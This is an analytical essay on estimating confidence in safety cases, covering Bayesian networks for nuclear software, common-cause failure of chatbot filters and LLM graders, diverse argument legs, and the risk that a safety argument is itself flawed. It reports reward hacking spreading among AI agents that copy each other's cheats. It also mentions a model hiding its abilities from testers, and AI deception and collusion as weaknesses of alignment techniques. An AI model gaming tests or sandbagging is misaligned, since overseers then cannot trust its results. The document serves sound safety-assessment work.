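Only one specification in a hundred is wrong, but wrong specifications account for 70% of the faulty systems that pass. If an assessor ignored this shared cause by deleting the arrow from the specification to the oracle, while keeping the oracle's overall reliability at 94%, the calculated chance that a faulty system passes would drop to 6.5%. The calculated doubt remaining after a pass would fall from 0.22% to 0.10%, an understatement of more than half.

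Bloomfield and Rushby instead report a 33.07% chance that a faulty system passes and 99.49% confidence after a pass. These results cannot follow from their printed tables, because the chance that a faulty system passes is an average of the entries in the bottom row, and the largest of those is 30%. Changing the 30% to 6/7 (about 86%) and including an extra node that they introduce later reproduces all four figures they give for this network. Someone may have typed 0.30 and 0.05 into a column that should add up to 1, and the software may have rescaled the column, which would turn 0.30 into exactly 6/7.

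The discrepancy affects their conclusion that the test is rather poor evidence. A correct system is about three times as likely to pass as a faulty one by their figures, but about seven times as likely by the printed tables.

Still, the pessimistic figure may be closer to the truth. A system and an oracle that follow the same wrong specification should nearly always agree, but the last table puts the chance at 30%, the same as for any other faulty system with a bad oracle. If the assessor added an arrow from the specification to the test result, and set the chance of a pass at 90% when the specification, system and oracle are all wrong, a faulty system would pass 34% of the time.

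### Adding the quality of the specification

The oracle is hard to check directly, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a node for the specification's testability, which is how likely tests derived from it are to reveal whether it is correct. Testability is high for 95% of correct specifications and 20% of wrong ones. The oracle's correctness depends on both the specification and its testability. If the specification is correct, the oracle is correct 99% of the time when testability is high and 70% when it is low. If the specification is wrong, those figures fall to 2% and 1%.

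These results again come from the printed tables.

| | Original network | Testability added but not assessed | Testability found to be high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty system passes | 14.1% | 13.7% | 7.6% |
| Correct system passes | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| System is correct, given a pass | 99.78% | 99.79% | 99.91% |
| System is correct, given a failure | 68% | 53% | 35% |

Adding the node hardly changes the first row until somebody assesses testability. A high result then makes a good oracle more likely and lowers the chance that the specification is wrong from 1% to 0.2%. It also makes a failed test more informative. In the original network, about two-thirds of the systems that fail are correct, so developers would have reason to dismiss a failure.

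An AI developer creates the same structure by training a model to follow a written policy and then giving that policy to an automated grader. If the policy omits some kind of harm, the model may cause it and the grader may miss it. An independent review of the policy could find the omission, but grading more conversations would not help much.

### Networks for nuclear software

Engineers began using Bayesian networks for software in the 1990s. Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini (1995), in *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks*, turned a safety case into a Bayesian network. At the time, a draft international standard set numerical targets for whole systems, the strictest below one failure in 10 million hours, but graded their software only in words, from "low" to "very high". Experts had to combine evidence about the development process, the product and the staff in their heads.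 Neil, Littlewood and Fenton, in *Applying Bayesian Belief Networks to System Dependability Assessment*, wanted experts to write that reasoning down as a network so that outsiders could examine it.

Some of the same researchers then tried this on nuclear computer systems in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997). *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) describes a first complete version, which covered one part of the assessment. To finish it, the researchers had to elicit one very large table about the performance of the design process, and difficult questions remained about how to elicit such tables.

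The NRC's network estimates how often a reactor protection system's software fails when the plant needs it. It divides development into five phases: requirements, design, implementation, testing and installation. Each phase has two hidden variables, the quality of the development work and the quality of the checking. Each variable can be high, medium or low, and an expert scores up to 18 activities, such as hazard analysis, to provide evidence about it. Development quality determines how many defects the phase adds per function point, a unit of software size based on what the program does. Checking quality determines what share of new and older defects the phase removes. Remaining defects pass to the next phase.

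Thirteen experts reviewed the structure, and experts from seven organisations supplied the probabilities. The researchers updated some of these with published industry data and the defect records of two trial systems. For each system, one expert then scored the activities.

| | Control system at an American test reactor | Prototype protection system from South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Size in function points | 41 | 56 |
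| Mean defects added | 121 | 162 |
| Mean defects remaining | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Mean chance of failure per demand | 6.0 in 10,000 | 9.5 in 10,000 |
| Median | 0.09 in 10,000 | 0.19 in 10,000 |
| 95th percentile | 14 in 10,000 | 24 in 10,000 |

The network estimates only the number of defects. To convert this to a failure probability, the researchers used the operating records of five groups of reactor protection systems, which showed no failures in about 4,500 demands. They left out one known failure in a related system because nobody knew how many demands that system had faced. A distribution fitted to these records had a mean of 5.5 failures in 10,000 demands. They assumed that a typical system had 50 function points and medium scores throughout, for which the network estimates 6.4 remaining defects. This gave an average of about one failure in 10,000 demands for each defect.

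The American system's result is therefore close to the average in the operating records mainly because 6.0 defects is close to 6.4. The network adjusts a known failure rate for similar systems up or down, but an AI developer building such a network would have no comparable rate to adjust.

The defect counts also look doubtful. For the American system, the network implies that checking removed about 115 defects, while the anomaly reports used as data list nine. Developers may have fixed many defects without filing a report. If the network overestimates defects by the same factor in every system, the error cancels out in the conversion, but nobody has shown that the factor is the same. For the Korean system, the researchers had to infer the size from lines of code, and their range of 42 to 120 function points gives 7 to 30 remaining defects.

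Even this network leaves out an important shared cause. The expert on the American system gave medium scores to seven checking activities in the design phase and low scores to nine. From this fairly even split, the network calculates a 99% probability that the quality of checking was low. It treats the sixteen scores as independent once the true quality is known. But one expert gave all of them, and a strict expert would have scored every activity lower. Adding a node for the expert's strictness would have made the result less certain.

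The NRC describes the project as a feasibility test and calls it "inappropriate" to base regulatory decisions on the results. Idaho National Laboratory has developed a related network, BAHAMAS, which traces software failures to human errors during development and does not rely on test data.

### Shortcuts for large tables

A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, which can take an expert many hours to fill in. Inserting intermediate nodes, which Idaho National Laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation* calls "divorcing", can reduce this number. For example, a node with six parents needs 64 probabilities, but if two intermediate nodes each summarise three of the parents, the three tables need only 20 in total (8 + 8 + 4).

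Hobbs and Lloyd (2012), in *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation*, used noisy-OR and noisy-AND tables, which need only one number for each parent. A noisy-OR table suits a claim that any one parent could establish. If parent *i* would establish the claim with probability *qᵢ* by itself, then

*P*(claim is true) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *qᵢ*), multiplying over the parents that are true.

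With *q* values of 0.9 and 0.8, the claim has a probability of 98% if both parents are true, and 90% if only the first is. If neither is true, the probability is zero, unless the assessor adds a "leak" to cover unlisted reasons the claim could be true.

A noisy-AND table suits a claim that normally needs all its parents but might survive without one. If the claim keeps a chance *rᵢ* of being true when only parent *i* is false, then

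*P*(claim is true) = ∏ *rᵢ*, multiplying over the parents that are false.

For example, the developer in Barrett and colleagues' cyber argument might miss an intermediate deadline and still shut its system down within seven days. If the chance of this is 40% when only detection is late and 50% when only the revision of the safety case is late, a noisy-AND table gives 20% when both are late. That is probably too high, because the two delays add up and could use most of the seven days. Both kinds of table assume that each parent acts separately, so an assessor should fill in the full table when the parents make each other's effects worse.

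Noisy-OR and noisy-AND tables do not make the parents themselves dependent. For that, the parents need a common cause further back in the network. Without one, a noisy-OR table gives the same answer as multiplying the doubts if each parent is enough by itself, and a noisy-AND table gives the product of the confidences if every parent is necessary.

### Networks generated from the argument

Software that converts an argument tree into a network can miss dependencies between subclaims. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a method that draws an arrow from each claim to the claim it supports, which gives the network the same shape as the tree. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the result has the complexity of Bayesian networks "while lacking their chief merit", the ability to model dependencies. Their own argument tree for the testing example lists the correct specification and the correct oracle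 as separate subclaims with no link between them, so a program that copied the tree would leave out the arrow that more than doubled the chance of a faulty system passing.

Standard network patterns can fail even more obviously. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tried extreme inputs in one such pattern, for a claim that a system is safe because its developers eliminated two hazards. When they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

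Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that building a network from an argument takes "a creative act". They cite examples such as Littlewood and Wright's network for testing combined with formal verification. Software could still do the tedious work of listing every dataset, team or model that appears under more than one claim, and the assessor would then decide which of these need a node.

A Bayesian network can also accompany the argument instead of replacing it. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes a company that prepares the same argument as the usual diagram for external auditors, who expect it, and as a network to convince its own safety engineers.

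### Networks for AI risk

Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for modelling the risks of advanced AI. One, from SaferAI, estimates the damage from attack scenarios. The other uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds, the points at which a developer has to act. They see two advantages in networks: a network can represent an attack whose later stages depend on earlier ones, and an assessor can update the network with benchmark results, red-team exercises and real incidents.

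An invented example shows how a network could set a threshold on a benchmark score. Suppose the chance that a model gives attackers real help is 2% if its score is low, 20% if it is medium and 70% if it is high. The yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is 1 in 200 if the model gives real help and 1 in 5,000 if it doesn't. The overall yearly chance of such an attack is then about 1 in 3,400 for a low score, 1 in 860 for a medium one and 1 in 280 for a high one. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the threshold is a medium score.

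Suppose that a red team fails to get real help from the model. If this would happen 30% of the time with a helpful model and 95% of the time with an unhelpful one, the risk given a medium score falls to about 1 in 1,800, back under the limit. No single benchmark score can therefore serve as the threshold, because the score at which the risk crosses the limit depends on the other evidence. A developer should fix the risk limit and the probability tables in advance, so that it can't adjust the tables after a bad result until the model passes.

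Jackson and colleagues warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them. Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops. Because attackers and defenders respond to each other, a network has to represent each period with a separate set of nodes, which multiplies the number of conditional probability tables.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a prototype Bayesian network for a narrower kind of AI, a self-parking car that relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians. The researchers started with a fault tree for a collision and turned each event into a node and each AND or OR gate into a probability table. Experts set the initial probabilities. Other nodes cover the training data, the testing, and how much the detector's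 outputs vary when random parts of it are switched off. As the car drives, sensors measure conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed, and the Bayesian network recalculates confidence in the detector.

This network comes from a fault tree, so it could have the same gaps as one generated from an argument, but the live sensor readings partly make up for them. For example, high speed makes it harder both to detect a pedestrian and to brake in time. Once the sensors have measured the speed, it no longer creates a hidden link between the two failures.

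One input is weak, however. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure how well the training data covers relevant situations by the share of samples that show them. A thousand pictures of one foggy car park would score well on that measure, but the detector would learn little from them about fog elsewhere. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate that the software works but do not compare its confidence figures with how often the detector was right. A chatbot would be harder to monitor this way, because nobody has a short list of measurable conditions, like fog and speed, that account for most of its failures.

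## Modelling dependence between safeguards and between safety arguments

Suppose a developer puts two filters around a chatbot, one that screens requests before they reach the chatbot and one that screens answers before they reach the user. Both filters may miss the same attacks. The developer may also have tested both with the same automated grader, so a fault in the grader would hide the misses of both. The safety case may also contain two arguments that the filters are good enough, both of which rely on the assumption that attackers will be amateurs.

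Dependent safeguards, dependent evidence and dependent arguments each need a different remedy. Replacing one filter with a very different kind reduces the number of attacks that both miss, but it does not fix a bad grader. A better grader lets the developer measure how often the filters fail together, without making them less alike. Neither change helps if the attackers are professionals.

### Two filters and a common cause

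Say each filter misses 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, both filters miss 0.01% of attacks. If the filters always miss the same attacks, both miss 1%. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers use for common-cause failures, gives results between these extremes. If two safeguards each fail with probability *q*, and a share *β* of those failures has a common cause, then

*P*(both fail) ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

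If *β* is 10%, this comes to 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the figure for independent filters.

| Common-cause share *β* | Two filters both miss | Three filters all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

With a 10% share, a third filter achieves almost nothing, and the developer would do better to reduce *β*. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. A chatbot developer could build the second filter on another company's model, or have it read the chatbot's internal activations instead of its text.

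Engineers can estimate *β* from decades of equipment records. An AI developer has no such records, but it can run both filters on the same attacks and count the joint misses. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 30,000 independent attacks without a joint miss to support the 0.01% joint miss rate that independence implies. Even then, the result would hold only for attackers like those in the test. Someone who keeps searching for a request that beats both filters will find common causes that a random sample of attacks rarely hits.

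### Why separately built programs fail together

Two teams can make the same mistakes without ever speaking to each other. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained this with a simple model in which some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

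*P*(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the probability that both filters miss if they are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 2% of requests are hard, each filter misses half of those, and neither misses anything else. Each filter then misses 1% of all requests, but both miss 2% × ¼, or 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected under independence. The filters fail independently on any one request, and the dependence appears only when averaging over requests.

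Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods and so find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If one filter does poorly on long documents and the other on rare languages, they could fail together less often than independent filters would.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

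Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI instead of human programmers. They used 23 models in five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The error appeared in programs from different companies' tools and in all three languages.

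Redundancy still helped, as voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting is good at removing an isolated fault like that. It can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

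Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in alignment techniques by reasoning from the literature, because nobody can run a technique a million times and count how often it leads to catastrophe. They point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

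They considered seven techniques:

- training on human feedback;
- training on AI feedback;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model;
- debate between AI systems in front of a human judge;
- representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and then trains a stronger system on the results;
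- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act.

They judged whether each one would be prone to fail under seven conditions: a high cost of safety, extreme or sudden gains in capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, "emergent misalignment" (in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly more generally), tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training.

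Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to current training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three gives a developer much less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only weakness the table lists for both. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI lacks that weakness.

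The table shows only whether a weakness exists, so an assessor can't calculate a *β* from it. Dung and Mai also deliberately chose general failure modes, which made some overlap likely, and they left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and it is most useful as a list of common causes for an assessor to investigate.

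### Failures that spread

In the models so far, a shared cause makes several safeguards fail, but one safeguard's failure does not cause another's. AI agents that read one another's work can also pass failures to each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass.

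The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and every agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

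The 44% and the 2% are an imperfect measure of influence, because the experimenters planted only one cheater per network and the other cheating neighbours arose during the experiment. A smaller experiment tested influence more directly by adding one accepted cheat to a team's shared record, which raised GPT-4.1's cheating from 9% to 86%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejecting the cheats didn't stop other agents from copying them. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. A safety case based only on the reviewer's catch rate would leave out this copying.

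The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. All the agents in the networks ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and they all followed the rule on a second problem. In the smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But a developer who tests agents one at a time can't learn how they behave after they see another agent fail. If a safety case relies on several AI monitors, the developer should either test them together or prevent them from seeing each other's verdicts.

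### Graders that make the same mistakes

Language models grade many of the tests in AI safety cases, so any mistakes they share become errors in the evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that better graders may also be less independent.

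A model used as a judge also overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In a safety case, this kind of error is dangerous because it would make a system seem safer than it is.

Some of the agreement arises because models in general are more likely to choose certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, some excess agreement remained. They then tried to predict it from the structure shared by two models' writing, measured with a file-compression program. The least similar pairs had about half the excess agreement of the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum).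 Differences in meaning between the models' answers had almost no association with excess agreement. The compression measure could help a developer to shortlist graders, but the rank correlation between dissimilarity and excess agreement is modest, at about −0.2.

Adding graders soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independence predicts fewer than one. The average correlation *ρ* between two judges' errors was 0.39. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the usual formula for converting such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

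*n*(effective) = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For nine judges, this is 2.2. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or 2.6.

The effective number describes how much an average of votes varies, and using it to calculate the chance that every judge fails is a mistake. For two graders that each miss a share *q* of harmful answers,

*P*(both miss) = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

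If two graders each have a miss probability *q* of 1% and their misses have a correlation *ρ* of 0.39, the probability that both miss is 0.40%. Their effective number is 1.44, but raising 1% to that power gives 0.13%, about a third of the correct figure. With a correlation of 0.1, the probability that both miss is 0.11%, the same as in the beta-factor model with a common-cause share of 10%.

Majority voting can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

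These measurements mostly come from exam-style questions with known answers, and errors in recognising dangerous behaviour could be more strongly or more weakly correlated than errors on those questions. To find out, a developer needs people to check a sample of the graded answers, including some on which all the graders agreed, because a mistake that every grader makes produces no disagreement.

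### Two argument legs for one claim

Safety engineers have long used a second argument leg to protect against a flaw in the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, cite Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose reactor protection system relied on software. The safety case had to justify a figure for the probability that this software would fail when needed. It followed a "special case" procedure in the British regulator's safety principles, with two legs. One was evidence about the quality of the design process, and the other was a direct evaluation of the finished system, including code analysis and operational testing.

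The regulator's approach would suit AI. One leg would cover how the developer trained the model, and the other would cover tests of the result by a separate team. If Feakins and colleagues are right that most AI safety cases begin with a finished model, those cases have only the testing leg.

Bloomfield and Littlewood, who first presented this work in 2003, worked out how much a second leg adds. Suppose each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, such as that the tests represent real use. Suppose also that the evidence leaves a 10% doubt even if the assumption is true. If a false assumption makes a leg worthless, the doubt after one leg is at most

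0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 19%,

so confidence is 81%. With two such legs, the answer depends on *r*, the chance that both assumptions are false:

doubt ≤ 0.1 × (1 − *r*) + *r*.

This formula cautiously treats two valid legs as no stronger than one. The doubt can be lower if the second leg is a mathematical proof, which leaves no doubt as long as its assumption is true. The claim can then be false only if both assumptions are false, or if only the proof's assumption is false and the test evidence misleads. The doubt is therefore at most 0.1 × (0.1 − *r*) + *r*.

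| Chance that both assumptions are false | Two testing legs | Testing and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% (independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81% | 90% |

In the last row, the second testing leg adds nothing to the 81%, and testing adds nothing to the 90% that the proof gives alone.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence between assumptions is as hard to believe as independence between programs. An engineer who discovers that the tests did not represent real use has learned that the team misunderstood something about the system, and should trust the specification less too. They mention a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light, in which laboratories around the world checked one another's work for more than a century and still gave error ranges that were too narrow.

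### When more good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to model a two-legged argument that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. One leg is a long test without failures, and the other is a formal verification that the program matches its specification. As in Bloomfield and Rushby's testing example, a wrong specification makes a wrong test oracle more likely.

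In a favourable example, each leg of the argument alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. Even here, multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, which understates the remaining doubt by a factor of three.

In another, much stranger example, the assessor starts at 80.0% confidence. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding successful verification to the failure-free tests multiplies the doubt by almost 90.

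This assessor thinks a program written to a correct specification has less than a 1% chance of passing verification. The model also assumes that any program passes verification against a wrong specification, so a pass is about 118 times as likely if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% after testing to 3.7%. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, which would have approved every output in the long test, so the test provides no reassurance in that case.

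Littlewood and Wright found this example by a numerical search and doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs it assumes. But the reasoning is sensible. Suppose a chatbot passes every check against its developer's written policy. Few models would pass if the policy were strict, but almost any would if it were vague, so a perfect score may be a reason to reread the policy.

Philosophers have found similar exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis, the idea that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* compares two cases in which the same source gives two positive reports. The reports are about the same predicted consequence of the hypothesis in one case and about different consequences in the other. The source is 75% likely to be reliable. If it is unreliable, it always gives the same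 answer, which has a one-third chance of being positive.

In their example, each consequence occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and almost never if it is false. The first positive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report about the same consequence leaves it at 79%, because it contains no new information. A second positive report about a different consequence lowers it to 67%, because both reports can be true only if two unlikely events occurred, and it is easier to believe that the source always answers yes. The probability of such a bias rises from 39% to 67%.

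An AI developer could meet this problem with a single automated grader. If the grader reports that a model passed two difficult and unrelated tests, each of which even a good model usually fails, the developer has reason to doubt the grader. Claveau and Grenier found that variety weakened the evidence in 28% of the combinations of probabilities they considered when the reports came from one source, and in 18% when they came from two independent sources. Replacing a fully shared source with two fully independent ones always strengthened the evidence, but making the sources only partly independent sometimes weakened it. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. A developer with one grader and money for one improvement would usually do better to buy a second, unrelated grader than another test.

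### Putting dependence into the estimate

When a safety case has two argument legs, an assessor can start by listing every dataset, grader, specification, team and assumption about attackers that both legs rely on. The assessor can then calculate confidence separately for when a shared item is sound and when it is not. For any remaining dependence, the assessor can use Fréchet bounds, which are the extremes possible when the dependence is unknown, and then vary the inputs to see which ones matter.

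Suppose two legs both rely on one automated grader, which is 95% likely to be reliable. If it is reliable, the first leg has a 4% chance of being unsound for some other reason, and the second has a 5% chance. Either leg is enough if it is sound. If the grader is unreliable, neither leg counts, and the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false. (All these figures are invented.)

With a reliable grader, the chance that both legs are unsound is between 0% and 4%, and it is 0.2% if the remaining flaws are independent. Overall confidence is 0.95 × 99.8%, or 94.8%, if those flaws are independent, and at least 0.95 × 96%, or 91.2%, even if they aren't. An assessor who forgot about the grader would give the legs total doubts of 8.8% and 9.75%, multiply them, and report 99.1% confidence.

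| Chance that the grader is reliable | Other flaws independent | Other flaws overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.8% | 86.4% |
| 95% | 94.8% | 91.2% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Improving the grader from 95% to 99% adds about four points in either column. Proving that the other flaws are independent adds just under four, and is probably much harder.

An assessor who suspects an overlap but can't name its cause can average over the independent and dependent cases, weighting each by its probability. In the earlier example, testing at 95%, static analysis at 90% and a 90% chance of independence gave 99.05%.

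That average shows where more work would help, because 0.5 of its 0.95 percentage points of doubt come from the one-in-ten chance of complete overlap, when only the stronger leg counts. Raising static analysis from 90% to 95% would therefore cut the doubt only to about 0.73%. If the legs were certain to be independent, the same improvement would halve the doubt, from 0.5% to 0.25%. The calculation has nearly the same form as the beta-factor model, so if both legs had a doubt of 1%, a 10% chance of complete overlap would give 0.11%, as it does for the two filters.

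### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way to avoid estimating how often two safeguards fail on the same input. It applies to a system with one complex channel and one that is simple enough to have a real chance of being perfect, meaning that it never fails in the relevant way. Let *p*(A) be the chance that the complex channel fails on a random use, and *p*(B) the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. Then

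*P*(both fail) ≤ *p*(A) × *p*(B).

If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 uses and the simple one is 99% likely to be perfect, the probability that both fail on the same use is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound cautiously assumes that the simple channel, if imperfect, fails every time the complex one does.

The multiplication is easier to justify here than for two failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee's problem arises because a hard input makes both programs more likely to fail. But the simple channel is either perfect or not, whatever the input, so a hard input can't make it less likely to be perfect.

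A claim of perfection also removes one of the paradoxes. In Littlewood and Wright's model, a test without failures can sometimes lower confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it can never lower confidence that the program is perfect, because a perfect program is certain to pass.

The assessor still has to estimate *p*(A) and *p*(B), and one misunderstanding could make both estimates wrong. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a misunderstanding would, in the worst case, add 1 in 1,000 to the bound, which is 100 times the original 1 in 100,000. This shared error resembles the state-of-knowledge correlation between two pumps whose failure rates are estimated from the same records. If an attacker can always defeat the complex channel, that channel no longer lowers the bound, which rises to 1%.

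A filter built on a language model cannot plausibly be perfect. A simple mechanism with a narrow job is a better candidate, such as a spending limit that the agent cannot change, or a computer with no network connection. Engineers could reasonably be 99% confident that an agent on such a computer cannot send data over the internet. But the computer would not stop the agent from giving a user dangerous advice, so to support a claim about that risk, the developer still has to estimate how often its filters fail together.

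## Allowing for the chance that the argument itself is wrong

A safety case that calculates a yearly risk of one in a million gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. A board deciding on a release needs the risk itself, which also depends on what could happen if the argument is unsound. Let *X* be the harmful event and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

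Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack with its model is one in a million. An assessor sees a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and would put the risk at 1 in 100 without it. (These figures are invented.) The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101, or about 1 in 10,000.

The chance that the argument is flawed accounts for 99% of this total. If the developer refined its analysis until the argument's estimate fell to 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000. Halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve the total.

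*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the best-known case for this calculation. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the report is flawed, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same formula under the name "chain of confidence", citing guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018).

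The second half of the formula uses the risk "absent this argument", which can be too low because the reason an argument fails may itself be evidence of higher risk. If a safety case fails because the model hid its abilities from the testers, an assessor should be more worried than if nobody had tested the model.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and have not destroyed the stars.

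Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

The safety case did turn out to have a flaw that the experts had missed. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so people would see a surviving planet even in a universe where such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The risk may therefore be very low even when the safety argument is flawed.

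The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create a black hole. Physicists published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them mentioned odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. No argument is reliable enough to justify using such a figure as the overall risk. Ord and colleagues asked what would make the risk acceptable. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume so low a figure without a further argument.

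They did admire how the physicists had built their case, with each new argument serving as a backup in case the previous one was wrong. The first argument is that any black hole would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, a black hole would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones on Earth. If that is wrong too, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

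### When nothing limits the damage

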